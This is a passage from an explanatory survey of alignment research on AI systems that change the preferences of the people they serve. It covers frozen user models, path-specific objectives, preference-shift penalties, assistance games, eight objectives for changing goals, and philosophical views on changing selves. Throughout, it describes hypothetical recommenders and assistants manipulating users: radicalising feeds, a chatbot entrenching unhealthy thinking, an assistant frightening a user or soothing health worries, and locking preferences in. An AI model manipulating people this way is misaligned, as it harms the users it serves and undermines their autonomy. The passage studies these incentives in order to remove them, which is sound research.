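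MONA also lowers performance, because a system that learns only plans its overseer can recognise as good will miss other good plans. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of move 37, which the Go program AlphaGo played in a 2016 game against the champion Lee Sedol and which experts at first took for a blunder. Farquhar and colleagues don't recommend MONA for current systems and see it as preparation for much more capable ones.

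### Scoring clicks against the user's original opinions

An older proposal by Everitt and colleagues lets a recommender plan ahead but rewards it for the clicks predicted by a separately trained model of the user's preferences, instead of the user's actual clicks. Changes in the real user's opinions then have no effect on the reward. The recommender still has an incentive to choose articles the user likes, since those have the most predicted clicks.

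In the earlier example, a recommender rewarded for real clicks shows the political post because it agitates the user, who then clicks with probability 0.6. If the reward comes from a model of the calm user, the political post scores 0.3 and the apolitical one 0.4, so the recommender shows the apolitical one. The company's real click rate then falls from 0.6 to 0.4.

Removing the motive depends on the model describing the original user. Everitt and colleagues warn that its predictions must not include the effects of earlier posts on the user's opinions. They suggest predicting how many clicks each post would get if offered on its own, and Carey and colleagues suggest showing each user only one post while collecting the data. *Discovering Agents* (2022) examines what happens if the company instead trains the model on its past user data, which is common practice. Predicted clicks then still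 depend on how people react to what they see. In the example, the company's records would show a click rate of 0.6 for the political post, because users were already agitated when they clicked. A recommender rewarded according to those predictions would still show the political post.

Collecting data one post at a time would remove only the effects of earlier posts. It wouldn't fix this example, because the post agitates the user before they click on it. *Discovering Agents* acknowledges that Everitt and colleagues probably had in mind a different way to derive the predictions, but a company would have to find one that works on real data.

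Carey and colleagues also warn that removing the incentive to control one variable achieves little if controlling a proxy for it leads to the same decisions. For instance, a recommender might get no reward for users' anger itself but get reward for comments, which angry users write more of.

Even a clean model of the original user becomes outdated. Kasirzadeh and Evans raised this problem for users who develop new interests on their own, and Carroll and colleagues show that it can have worse effects than dull recommendations. They imagine a therapy chatbot whose designers learn what a user named Charlie wants and then train it to satisfy those wants over many conversations. If Charlie begins by endorsing unhealthy patterns of thought, the chatbot will encourage them, even if he would otherwise have come to question them. Updating the model regularly may not help, because by the time of the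 update the chatbot may have kept Charlie in a state of mind where he asks for the same thing again.

Scoring outcomes by a person's initial preferences can also lead a system to change the preferences it was meant to protect. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit. Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate it once he became one. A system that scores everything by his initial wishes encourages him to become a poet and remain one, although Derek, once a poet, scores every step of that life at −10. In a causal influence diagram, this need not count as an incentive to control Derek's preferences, because the reward can come from his being a poet, with the change in his preferences as a side effect. The outcome is no better for Derek in that case.

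### Path-specific objectives

In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) treat the frozen model as one case of a more general method. They first divide the state into two parts. The delicate part, $Z$, contains whatever is both hard to specify a reward for and easy to harm by deliberate influence. Their main example is political beliefs, since it may be wrong for a company to rank its users' beliefs at all. The robust part, $S$, contains everything else. For a news recommender, $Z$ might hold users' opinions, and $S$ their click records and how often they visit.

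The system may pursue reward through $S$ but not through $Z$. To score a candidate action $a$, the designer lets it have its usual effects on $S$ but sets $Z$ to the values it would have had after some default action $\bar a$. The score is the total reward in this imaginary situation:

$$\mathcal{U}_{\pi,\, a,\, Z_{\bar a}}$$

The policy $\pi$ is the one the system currently expects to follow afterwards. Ordinary training would use $Z_a$, the opinions that action $a$ actually produces. Because $Z_{\bar a}$ is the same for every candidate action, no path runs from the action through the user's opinions to the score, so the system has no instrumental control incentive on those opinions.

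Farquhar and colleagues offer three ways to fill in $Z_{\bar a}$. The most principled is to simulate how opinions would develop under a policy the designer trusts. If that is too hard, the designer can write a rule for how opinions tend to change, or hold them at their current values. Holding them fixed reproduces the frozen model. The other two options partly address the objection that the frozen model goes out of date, because they let the reference opinions develop over time, though not in response to the action the system is considering.

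They illustrate the method with an agent trying to reach an ice cream before it melts. A person stands on the short path beside a river, and the person's position is the delicate state.

| Action | Person on the path | Person in the river |
|---|---|---|
| Take the long way | reward 1, episode ends | reward 1, episode ends |
| Take the short way | nothing happens | reward 10, episode ends |
| Barge | person falls in, reward 0 | nothing happens |

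A standard agent barges the person into the river and takes the short way, for a total of 10. The path-specific agent scores its options as if the person will stay on the path whatever the agent does, so it sees no gain from barging, takes the long way and earns 1. If a designer thought to add a penalty of 11 for barging, the standard agent's behaviour would score −1 and the path-specific agent's would still score 1. The path-specific agent does better on this score even if nobody writes the penalty. The penalty would be easy to write in this example, but it might not be for changes in someone's political views.

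If the person falls in for some other reason, the path-specific agent takes the short way. It has no motive to push the person in or to pull them out. This lack of motive can be an advantage when applied to people's preferences. Krueger and colleagues point out that having no incentive to change people's preferences is different from having an incentive to preserve them. An incentive to preserve them would give a system a reason to stop people from changing their minds in response to good arguments.

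#### Why experiments can't measure the effect

The score is for a situation that never occurs, in which a user sees one article but has the opinions a different article would have produced. Farquhar and colleagues show that, for effects that take more than one step, experiments generally can't determine what the reward would be.

The difficulty comes from variables such as the user's click record after the first recommendation, $S_1$. The record affects reward along a permitted path, by helping determine what happens to the robust state next, and along a forbidden path, by influencing the user's later opinions. To calculate the score, the designer needs the value of $S_1$ that follows from the actual recommendation for the permitted path, and the value that follows from the default recommendation for the forbidden one. Each real user has only one click record, so even randomly assigning recommendations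 to a million people wouldn't provide both values for any of them.

In a simulator, the designer can rerun the same user with different inputs, which solves the problem if the simulator is accurate. Outside a simulator, the designer needs further assumptions about how the two imaginary histories relate. Farquhar and colleagues note that a poor estimate of $Z_{\bar a}$ still removes the incentive, provided the estimate doesn't depend on the system's action. An error in the estimate therefore mostly makes the system less useful, because it serves a user who doesn't exist. The designer also has to draw the right graph, observe enough of people's opinions to model them, and decide which parts of a person are delicate, which is an ethical question.

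#### Stability

Removing the incentive makes a system safe only if the delicate state is also stable, meaning that actions not aimed at changing it are unlikely to do much harm. Farquhar and colleagues compare such a state to a puzzle box, which opens easily if someone presses the right spots but stays shut if they fumble with it or even use it as a mallet.

They tested their method in Krueger and colleagues' simulated news service, treating users' interests as delicate and their loyalty as robust. This reflects a judgement that a company may try to win loyalty through good service but shouldn't try to change what people are interested in. During population-based training, they scored the recommenders as if users had the default interests. All three ways of choosing the defaults reduced the change in users' interests, with little loss of accuracy and less than 15% extra training time. Context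 swapping reduced the change in interests at first, by slowing learning, but eventually increased it.

The simulated users' interests still changed. Even random recommendations caused some drift, because these users become more interested in whatever they see. An accurate recommender causes faster drift, even with no incentive to do so, because it keeps showing them the same topics. Since these users' interests are not stable, removing the incentive could reduce the problem but not eliminate it.

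The same limit applies to reallyeli's explanation of extreme feeds, which is that extreme content gets clicks from people as they already are and radicalises them as a by-product. A path-specific recommender would have the same incentive to show that content. Farquhar and colleagues describe a similar case but leave it to future work. They also point out that frozen preference models and context swapping need stability just as much, which earlier work hadn't acknowledged.

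Nobody has a general way to prove that a state is stable, though a single bad outcome can show that it isn't. Farquhar and colleagues suggest that political preferences may be fairly stable, because people already encounter attempts to influence them from many directions. This is a reasonable guess about a feed that competes with friends, newspapers and rival platforms, but it seems less safe for someone who gets most of their news or conversation from one system.

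### Estimating and penalising changes in preferences

If a system can harm users through side effects, its designer has to examine its effects on them as well as its incentives. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) propose predicting, before deployment, how a recommender would change its users, and training it to avoid suspicious changes.

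The prediction comes from records of which items past recommenders offered and which ones users chose. Since nobody can observe preferences directly, the researchers assume that users are more likely to choose items they find more engaging. They train a neural network to infer a user's next preferences from the user's history, and judge it by how likely those preferences make the user's actual next choice. To test a new recommender, they let it make an offer to a simulated user, draw a choice from the network's predictions, add the choice to the history and repeat.

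The designer also needs a way to tell which changes are suspicious. Carroll and colleagues don't try to define good changes. They instead pick some "safe shifts" that they trust not to be too bad, and penalise departures from them. One option is no change at all. The other is natural drift, which they approximate by the way preferences would develop if users got random recommendations. The training objective adds three measures of engagement at each step:

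$$E_t(\text{now}) + w_1\, E_t(\text{start}) + w_2\, E_t(\text{random})$$

All three terms measure how engaging users would find the items they choose under the new recommender. The first uses the preferences users have by then, the second uses the preferences they started with, and the third uses the preferences they would have had under random recommendations. The weights $w_1$ and $w_2$ set the strength of the penalty, and in the experiments all three terms counted equally.

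Carroll and colleagues tested this on simulated users, whose true preferences they could look up. They made users with certain preferences choose more predictably, which allowed a recommender to get more engagement by moving people towards those preferences. In the results below, the recommenders trained directly on the simulated users, without the learned model:

| Recommender | Current preferences | Initial preferences | Preferences under random recommendations | Sum |
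|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short horizon | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Long horizon | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Short horizon, penalised | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |
| Long horizon, penalised | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

The long-horizon recommender got the most engagement and moved most users' preferences into the same small region. The items users ended up choosing had slightly negative value when measured by their initial preferences. The short-horizon recommender pushed users in the same direction, but less strongly. With the penalty, the long-horizon recommender kept users much closer to both reference points.

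The rise in the sum from 6.33 to 16.05 is weaker evidence than it looks, because the penalised recommender was designed to maximise that sum. The better evidence is that users' preferences visibly stayed closer to where they started and to their natural drift. Carroll and colleagues describe the loss of engagement as slight, but it fell from 7.49 to 5.28, or about 30%, which would probably matter to a company that sells advertising.

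The penalty also differs from a path-specific objective because the first term still rewards the recommender for making users more profitable, so a large enough gain could outweigh the penalty. The other two terms can create a separate motive, because they depend on what users actually choose and the recommender can raise them by keeping users' preferences close to the reference points. Carroll and colleagues say they don't want a system that actively keeps preferences static, which is one reason they combine several measures. Using random recommendations as the reference helps because it allows some change, but Farquhar, Carey and Everitt's simulation shows that such recommendations can shift preferences too.

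A real company couldn't look up its users' true preferences, so Carroll and colleagues repeated the test with the learned model. They trained long-horizon recommenders on simulated choices from the model and compared its estimate of the sum with the true value:

| Recommender trained on the learned model | Estimated sum | True sum |
|---|---|---|
| Long horizon | 7.17 | 3.36 |
| Long horizon, penalised | 15.15 | 15.52 |

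The model ranked the two recommenders correctly, and training on it produced a penalised recommender almost as good as the one trained on the simulated users directly. But its estimate for the unpenalised recommender was more than twice the true value. This may be because that recommender led users into situations that the records barely covered. If so, a company could use such estimates to choose between recommenders, but a fixed pass mark would be easiest to meet for the recommenders that change people most.

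## The view that the system should serve people's own goals, and what happens when goals change

The methods described so far start with a recommender that is rewarded for clicks, and try to keep it from gaining reward through changes in the user. Another approach replaces that reward with one for advancing the person's own goal, which the system has to learn. Clicks are then evidence of what the person wants, but earn no reward themselves.

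### Assistance games

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) gave this approach its standard mathematical form, which researchers now usually call an assistance game. The paper starts from inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function from someone's behaviour but has two flaws as a way to build a helpful robot. First, if a robot adopted the reward function of a person who wants coffee, it would try to get coffee for itself, when it should try to get coffee for her. Second, the method assumes that she acts as though no robot were there, whereas people who want help explain things and give demonstrations.

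An assistance game has two players, a human $H$ and a robot $R$. At the start, chance fixes the state of the world and a parameter $\theta$, which here describes the human's goal. The human knows $\theta$, and the robot knows only how likely each value was. At every step both players see the state, both act, and both receive the same reward:

$$r_t = R(s_t, a^H_t, a^R_t; \theta)$$

Because the human and the robot share the reward, the human gains by teaching and the robot gains by learning, without a separate reward for either activity. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give an example in which a paperclip is worth $\theta$ to the human and a staple is worth $1 - \theta$. The human first makes two items while the robot watches. The robot then makes either 50 of each or 90 of one kind.

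Suppose that a person values a paperclip at $\theta = 0.52$ and a staple at $1 - \theta = 0.48$, and that the robot helping her considers all values of $\theta$ between 0 and 1 equally likely. If she were working alone, she would make two paperclips, worth 1.04, rather than one of each, worth 1. If she makes two paperclips and the robot assumes she chose as if alone, it concludes that $\theta$ is between 0.5 and 1 and makes 90 paperclips, which are worth 46.8 to her. If she makes one of each instead, and the robot understands that she is nearly indifferent, it makes 50 of each, worth 50. She gives up 0.04 on her own items and gains 3.2 on the robot's. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that acting as if alone is not, in general, part of the best joint plan.

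For years researchers could solve only tiny versions of the game. In *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018) cut the computation by an exponential factor and dropped the assumption that the human is perfectly rational. Most early examples still had about ten possible goals or fewer, while *AssistanceZero* (2025) works with roughly $10^{400}$.

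### What a fixed goal protects

In the equation for the reward, the goal $\theta$ has no time index. The players' actions affect the next state of the world but cannot change the goal. In a causal influence diagram, no arrow leads from the robot's decision to $\theta$, so no path from that decision to reward passes through $\theta$, and the robot has no incentive to control it. The user in the earlier example clicks on a political post more often when worked up, but a recommender in an assistance game gains nothing from her extra clicks unless reading the post serves the goal she already had.

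This works only if the reward depends on her actual goal and not on the system's conclusion about it. If a designer scored a system by whatever goal it ended up attributing to the user, it could do well by asking leading questions until the answers pointed to a goal that was easy to satisfy. In an assistance game, leading questions would only leave the robot worse informed about the $\theta$ that determines its reward. *Learning and manipulating learning*, a post introducing a 2020 paper on the subject, warns that this mistake is easy to make. Even a seemingly innocent process like starting with a prior and updating it on evidence can let an AI manipulate what it learns, because the designer has to specify how facts about the world bear on facts about preferences. Since nobody can observe $\theta$ directly, any real system has to learn from a stand-in, such as ratings or choices, and the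 guarantee depends on how accurately the stand-in reflects $\theta$.

The guarantee also covers only the person's goal. Her beliefs and moods are part of the changing state. Suppose her goal is to stay healthy, and an assistant can steer her away from a pastry by exaggerating the risk of diabetes. The assistant's message affects her belief, which affects her choice and therefore the shared reward, so the assistant has an incentive to control her belief. Doing so serves her goal, but many people would still call it manipulation.

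A robot may also steer someone's behaviour to learn their goal. *Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition* (2026) describes robots that plan a few steps ahead and choose actions that push a person into situations where their next move will reveal more about their goal. This does not change the goal, and it may help the person in a collaboration, but a robot competing against the person can use the same technique.

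### The person inside the dynamics again

It would be natural to credit this protection to the fact that the human is a player in the game and not part of the environment. But the game can be rewritten with the human back in the environment. Suppose her behaviour follows a rule $\pi^H$ that depends only on the current state and her goal. From the robot's side, the transition function becomes

$$T'(s' \mid s, \theta, a^R) = \sum_{a^H} \pi^H(a^H \mid s, \theta)\, T(s' \mid s, a^H, a^R)$$

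Her actions are now part of the dynamics, and $\theta$ is a hidden part of the state. The result is a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), an MDP whose state the decision-maker can't fully see. An earlier model by Fern and colleagues had this form, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe it as treating the human as part of the environment. The robot still has no incentive to change her goal, because $\theta$ is still fixed and still determines the reward. If a designer kept the human as a player but rewarded the robot for clicks, the incentive would return, so the protection comes from the objective.

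The two-player version can represent her decision to teach the robot, which a model that fixes her behaviour in advance cannot. The robot also needs to know how her behaviour depends on her goal, since a click is stronger evidence of what she wants if she opens only what she wants than if she opens everything. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) calls it a distinctive feature of assistance games that what the robot learns from an action depends on the human's entire policy.

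Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove a different reduction to a single decision-maker, which is easy to confuse with this one. In their POMDP, an imaginary coordinator chooses policies for both players before the human sees $\theta$, so the human isn't treated as part of the environment. The reduction shows how to compute the best joint plan, and that the robot needs to remember only the current state and its beliefs about $\theta$.

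### Letting the goal move

A first step towards realism is to let the goal change for reasons unconnected with the system. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies a game with a new preference in every round. The human sees the preference and acts, and the assistant sees only the action. The paper measures success by regret, the gap between what the pair earned and what the best fixed pair of policies would have earned in hindsight. It gives efficient methods that in the long run earn, on average, at least $1 - 1/e$ (about 63%) of that best total. It also proves that no efficient method can guarantee a larger share unless a widely held conjecture in complexity theory is false.

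These guarantees hold only if nature fixes the whole sequence of preferences before play begins. They fail if an adversary can choose each preference after seeing how the pair has played. Suppose there are three possible preferences, the human can send one of only two signals each round, and the assistant earns a point for guessing the current preference. In hindsight, some fixed code would have been right at least two-thirds of the time. But the adversary can always pick a preference that the pair has at most an even chance of communicating, so the pair falls short of that code by at least a sixth of a point per round, however long they play.

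That adversary is trying to make the assistant fail, whereas a recommender that changes its users does better by moving them towards preferences that are easy to satisfy. The theorem is therefore about how hard it is to learn preferences that change, and doesn't address what a system would do if it could choose them.

That requires a model in which a person's goal can respond to the system, such as Carroll and colleagues' Dynamic Reward Markov decision process, used earlier to describe Bob and the conspiracy theories. In an assistance game, each person has one $\theta$ for the whole game, whereas in this model the system's actions can change $\theta$ at every step, to any value in a set $\Theta$ of possible cognitive states.

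"Serve the person's goal" is an incomplete instruction when the person's goals change. Carroll and colleagues give the example of a woman with health problems who tells her AI assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later she asks it to forget that and order fast food. If the designers had trained the assistant to maximise her future satisfaction, it might have learned to soothe her worries about her health, because that satisfies her more reliably than nagging. She would end up content in a way that would have horrified her earlier self.

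Suppose we score every step using a single $\theta$, whatever state the person is actually in. A policy is optimal with respect to $\theta$ if no other policy has a higher expected total score. A problem is normatively ambiguous if no single policy is optimal with respect to every $\theta$ the person could reach. Bob's case is ambiguous because the best policy by the natural Bob's scores never shows conspiracy content, while the best policy by the converted Bob's scores always shows it. An ordinary MDP has only one reward function, so it can't be ambiguous in this way.

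### Eight ways to choose

Any objective for such a system has to specify whose scores count at each step. Carroll and colleagues compare eight:

| Objective | What the system maximises | Appeal | Failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | each step's score from the person as they are at that step | whoever lives through a moment judges it | rewards turning people into higher scorers |
| Final reward | every step's score from the person as they are at the end | people often judge better in hindsight | the system can shape the judge |
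| Initial reward | every step's score from the person as they are at the start | a later change of mind can't raise any score | locks people in, and may change them anyway |
| Natural-shifts reward | each step's score from the person as they would have been by then without the system | leaves room for ordinary growth | gives up on helping people grow further, and can still cause unwanted change |
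| Constrained real-time reward | real-time reward, using only policies that leave the person's development as it would have been | rules out influence altogether | often permits only inaction |
| Myopic reward | the next step's score from the person as they are now | leaves no future reward to exploit | permits quick influence such as clickbait, and weakens the system |
| Privileged reward | every step's score from one chosen version of the person | works if the choice is right | someone has to choose, and the person may still move away from the chosen version |
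| ParetoUD | finds a policy that no version of the person rates below inaction, and that nobody can improve for one version without making it worse for another | leaves no version worse off than if the system did not exist | often permits only inaction |

Several of these are already in use, though designers seldom choose them explicitly. A recommender trained on clicks over a long session roughly follows real-time reward. Chatbot training in which people compare finished replies resembles final reward, because raters judge each reply after reading it, when it may already have flattered or persuaded them. With final reward, converting Bob is worthwhile even at a horizon of 1, because Bob assigns the score after he has been converted.

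A standard assistance game sets the person's goal once, at the start, so its objective comes closest to initial reward. But a robot in such a game would mistake a change of mind for evidence of a goal the person had held all along. If Bob became a conspiracy theorist, the robot would conclude that he had always wanted conspiracy theories and would start serving that goal, even though it hadn't planned the change.

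Carroll and colleagues show how to rewrite the problem as an ordinary MDP once a designer has picked an objective. The state records the whole history, and the system gets a single reward at the end, equal to the chosen total. This doesn't help anyone pick the objective, and the scores alone can't determine the choice either. Bob and Diana, the woman on the couch with the training app, have identical tables of scores, so no general rule that uses only the scores can make the system nudge Diana and leave Bob alone.

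### Lock-in

How well initial reward works depends on the person's state when the system learns what he wants. The system can't improve its score by changing his wants later, which makes this objective look safest, and it does leave Bob alone if he starts in his natural state. But if he is already a conspiracy theorist, the system shows him the content at every step, because by his initial standard that totals 1,000 over ten steps, while doing nothing totals −1,000. Showing him the content also keeps him as he is.

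Suppose a friend talks Bob out of his beliefs halfway through. Bob now scores the content at −100, but the system still counts each exposure as +100, so its best policy is to convert him back. Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in.

A system that maximizes real-time reward would also keep showing Bob the content. If it stops, the converted Bob scores the first step at −100 and the natural Bob scores the other nine at 10 each, for a total of −10, compared with 1,000 if it continues. A system that maximizes natural-shifts reward would show him the content once more and then stop. Left alone, Bob would return to his natural state after one step, so this reward uses the natural Bob's scores from the second step onwards.

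Lock-in can also mean blocking an experience that would broaden someone's tastes. Carroll and colleagues imagine a person and a robot cooking together in a video game. Besides the team's score, the person gets $\theta$ points for each onion put in a pot and $1 - \theta$ for each finished soup served. Doing a job makes the person like it more. Each onion moves $\theta$ halfway towards 1, and each soup halves $\theta$. Suppose the person starts at $\theta = 0$, caring only about serving, and passes the onions on the way back from another part of the kitchen. Putting one in the pot would help the team and take almost no effort. But it would raise $\theta$ to one half, and the person would then prefer a division of work that involves less serving. A robot working for the person's initial tastes therefore has a reason to stop the person from adding the onion.

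Under real-time reward, the same robot has a reason to do the reverse. Each soup takes three onions but is served only once, so someone who loves onions can collect up to two more points per soup than someone who loves serving. The robot could block the plates until the person gave up on serving and learned to like onions.

### Derek the poet

A system working for initial reward harms Bob by preventing change. Such a system can also push someone into a change that makes them miserable. Carroll and colleagues give the example of Derek, a would-be poet taken from Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984). Derek doesn't pursue his ambition on his own, but his AI assistant could motivate him to, and he would then score each step of a poet's life at −10.

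Carroll and colleagues conclude that maximizing initial reward can be arbitrarily bad for the person who has to live with the result. Suppose, using hypothetical figures, that the ambitious Derek scores each step as a poet at +10 and each step without poetry at 0. Over ten steps, an assistant that maximizes initial reward encourages him, because encouraging him throughout totals 100 and leaving him alone totals 0. But Derek is still ambitious only in the first step, which he scores at +10 at the time. He hates the life in the other nine and scores each at −10, for a total of −80. If he hated it a hundred times as much, his total would be −8,990, but the assistant would still calculate 100.

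Using natural drift as the standard, which helped Bob, doesn't help Derek. Without the assistant, he would never have become a poet, so he would have kept wanting to be one. That version of Derek sets the standard at every step, so the assistant encourages the actual Derek as before. Path-specific objectives with naturally drifting defaults have the same weakness, since Carroll and colleagues classify them as a form of natural-shifts reward.

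Derek's change of heart is only a side effect, but in another example the assistant changes what someone wants in order to change what he does. A man wants to drink two units of water a day but drinks only one, because he always drinks one less than he aims for. An assistant that frightens him about dehydration can raise his target to three, so that he drinks two. His score rises from −1 to 0 by his original standard, but he scores the same intake at −5 by his new one, because he is still short of his target and is now anxious as well. Always scoring outcomes by a person's original preferences removes any reward for making those preferences easier to satisfy, but the system may still gain by changing them in order to change the person's behavior.

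In these cases, no objective is both safe and useful. Under initial, natural-shifts and myopic reward, the system leaves the natural Bob alone but pushes Derek into poetry. Under real-time reward, it does the reverse. Final reward fails with both men. Under it, the system encourages Derek until the last step and then stops, which presumably lets him regain his ambition in time to approve of the years he hated. Under constrained real-time reward and ParetoUD, the system leaves both men alone, but only because it does nothing.

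### A veto for every version of the person

ParetoUD is Carroll and colleagues' own proposal. The letters UD stand for unambiguous desirability. A policy $\pi$ has this property if

$$EU_\theta(\pi) \geq EU_\theta(\pi_{\text{noop}}) \quad \text{for all } \theta \in \Theta$$

where $\pi_{\text{noop}}$ is the policy of doing nothing and $EU_\theta$ is the expected total as judged by $\theta$ throughout. Among the policies that pass, the system picks one that nobody can improve for one version of the person without making it worse for another. It never has to compare the strength of one version's feelings with another's, so it avoids an assumption that makes real-time reward contentious.

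The rule can allow influence. Carroll and colleagues describe Taylor, who is stuck between becoming a cook and becoming a teacher. After taking up either career, Taylor would prefer it to the other, but every version of Taylor agrees that staying stuck is worst, so the rule lets the system encourage either one.

Such agreement is rare, and a single objection blocks a policy. If the app nudges Diana once, the tired Diana scores that step at −100 instead of +10, so the nudge fails the test. The energised Diana would score ten steps of inaction at −1,000 and ten nudges at +1,000, but this makes no difference, because a policy fails if it is worse than inaction for any version of her, however bad inaction is for another. The condition also covers every version of the person that some policy could produce, so a helpful action could fail because of an objection from a version of Diana who would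 exist only if some other policy had manipulated her.

*Constructive Alignment* (2026), which builds on this work, also predicts that the rule will recommend inaction in most real situations. One of its reasons, that inaction leaves the person's reward function unchanged, is slightly off, because people also change when left alone, and Carroll and colleagues use that natural development as their baseline. Inaction always passes the first test because it can't be worse than itself. It fails the second whenever another policy is better for one version of the person and worse for none, but with many versions, such a policy may not exist.

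Carroll and colleagues accept this, and suggest that if a system can do nothing unambiguously good, its designers should ask whether to build it. More hopefully, they also suggest that an AI system might make acceptable trade-offs without knowing which are optimal. People have no agreed theory of how to help someone whose wants are changing, yet parents, teachers and friends mostly help in ways that others find acceptable. Similarly, societies hold elections even though social choice theorists have proved that no voting system can satisfy every reasonable requirement.

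This seems right as far as it goes, since a teacher doesn't need a theory of how people change to know that a pupil should learn to read. But reinforcement learning trains a system to maximise a number, which a teacher doesn't do, and a system that searches hard for high scores will tend to find cases where unacceptable behaviour scores well. A teacher's pupils, colleagues and employer can also object. The reply therefore supports looking for limits on how a system may influence people, or for ways to let people overrule it, more than it supports any of the eight objectives.

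### Which selves should count

Carroll and colleagues match initial reward with Parfit's "present-aim theory", on which a person should act on the aims they have now, without giving special weight to later ones. An assistant that replanned at every step would follow that theory more closely than one that fixed the person's aims once. Parfit also held that we have no reason to fulfil desires we no longer care about, which counts against keeping Derek at his desk for an ambition he has lost. Luper, in *Past Desires and the Dead*, doubts Parfit's case for this claim.

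Final reward has a counterpart in public policy. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein, who popularised the idea of governments nudging people towards better choices, proposed that a nudge is legitimate if the people nudged would, when well informed and rational, judge themselves better off afterwards. Pettigrew (2022), in *Nudging for changing selves*, explains why this test fails when the choice changes a person's values. He imagines being childless and preferring to stay so, while knowing that if he adopted a child he would come to love the child and be glad. A government that nudged him into adopting would pass the test, because the nudge would have changed the values he uses to judge it.

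He adds a harsher case, adapted from the philosopher Elizabeth Harman. Deborah has a virus that would give any child she conceived now a very high chance of aggressive cancer at around age forty. If she waits three months, the risk disappears. If she doesn't wait, she will love her child and would not exchange that child for another, so she will be glad she went ahead. Her future gladness is plainly a bad reason to go ahead, yet she would still be glad even if she had ideal information and reasoned perfectly.

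Like privileged reward, the idealised judge requires someone to make a choice. Pettigrew considers a nudge to raise a monthly pension contribution from £140 to £200. Someone who cares little about the distant future would refuse the increase. Whether the nudge is legitimate depends on whether the ideal version of that person would still discount the future, and experts disagree about whether doing so is irrational.

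An obvious fix is to ask the person both before and after the change. Pettigrew argues that this fails too if each answer reflects only the values held at the time. In *Choosing for changing selves I*, he starts by treating a person as a collective of past, present and future selves with different values, and combines those values to make a decision. According to Carroll and colleagues, his test for nudges still requires judgements before and after to agree, but each judgement must give some weight to the person's values at other times. They regard unambiguous desirability as a generalisation of this test to long sequences of actions.

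Giving every self some weight avoids the vetoes that paralyse ParetoUD. Derek's years of unhappiness and his ambition would both count. But someone has to set the weights, and Carroll and colleagues point out that if a person resets them at every decision, even reasonable weights can produce inconsistent plans. Weights create another problem when a system can influence which selves come to exist. If the converted Bob has any fixed weight per step, the system may be able to gain by making Bob spend more steps converted. Pettigrew's theory was made for people deciding about their own lives, where nobody else stands to gain from the outcome.

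Nora Ammann asks how the change came about rather than which self should judge it. In *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment*, she argues that human values are malleable, that some changes in them are legitimate and others are not, and that AI systems are increasingly able to affect which ones happen. *The Value Change Problem (sequence)* states that AI systems must "neither cause value change illegitimately, nor forestall legitimate cases". Real-time and final reward tend to breach the first requirement, and lock-in breaches the second. On this view Bob and Diana can differ despite identical scores, because the content that converts Bob may work by deceiving him, while the app only gets Diana off the couch. But a designer would need an account of legitimacy, which scores from before and after the change don't provide.

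*AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) notes that personalised assistants can treat a user's currently inferred preferences as settled, and so drift out of line with the user and with society. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) examines which moral judgements an AI system should follow when people's judgements shift over time, and its answer depends on why they shifted. The system should follow the later decisions if they reflect better-formed preferences, but keep presenting cases and wait if the preferences have not yet settled. Both recommendations require information about how a person came to change their mind, which neither a click record nor a single rating provides.

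## The view that people are players who adapt, and how such models are used to influence them

People adjust to a system once they notice how it behaves, and most of the models described so far leave this out. Trivedi and colleagues argue that mainstream AI research overlooks it too, and they call its approach "solipsistic", after the philosophical position that only one's own mind exists. They say designers assume that the system doesn't affect the process that produces its data, that the world will look the same after deployment as in training, and that nobody else is optimising. This makes other people part of the state, as patterns for the system to predict and exploit.

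### From a decision process to a game

Trivedi and colleagues replace the MDP with a Markov game, in which each player has its own reward function. An MDP has a best policy, but in a game each player's best policy depends on the policies of the others. Theorists therefore look for equilibria, combinations of policies where no player can do better by changing only its own. A game often has several equilibria, and some may be much worse than others for everyone.

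From the system's side, the user's behaviour still looks like part of the dynamics:

$$P_{\pi}(s' \mid s, a) = \sum_{a^H} \pi^H_{\pi}(a^H \mid s)\, P(s' \mid s, a, a^H)$$

This is almost the same sum that put the human back into the environment of an assistance game, except that the user's rule, $\pi^H_{\pi}$, now depends on the system's policy $\pi$. Trivedi and colleagues call the resulting change in the dynamics endogenous non-stationarity, to distinguish it from changes with outside causes, such as the seasons. Car insurers face it when they set premiums from monitored speed and braking. Drivers who know about the monitoring may drive differently, and then the old records no longer describe how they drive.

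Let $J_{\text{train}}$ be the reward a policy would earn if people behaved as they did in the old data, and $J_{\text{deploy}}$ the reward it earns once they have responded. If $w$ stands for the policy's adjustable parameters, the policy is self-undermining when

$$\nabla_w J_{\text{train}} \cdot \nabla_w J_{\text{deploy}} < 0$$

In other words, the adjustment that most improves results on the old data makes results in use worse.

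Suppose a hypothetical program screens job applicants and gives weight $w$ to a certain keyword. In past applications the keyword was a sign of skill, so the program's score on old data is $10w$. Once applicants find out, they add the keyword whether or not they have the skill, which lowers the program's score by $8w^2$. Its real performance is therefore $10w - 8w^2$, which peaks at $w = 0.625$. Raising $w$ beyond that point still improves the score on old data but makes the program worse in use, and at $w = 1$ the two scores are 10 and 2.

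Trivedi and colleagues prove that this happens if people respond strongly enough and their responses hurt the system. The second condition limits how far the result applies to manipulation. Applicants who game a screening program hurt it. A reader whom a news feed has made more partisan has also adapted, but she now clicks more, which reinforces the feed's success. Trivedi and colleagues cover such cases with a separate idea, equilibrium selection risk, which is the loss in welfare when a new system moves a society from a good equilibrium to a worse one. That loss may fall entirely on people other than the system's owner, who then has no commercial reason to avoid it.

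### Users who train their recommender

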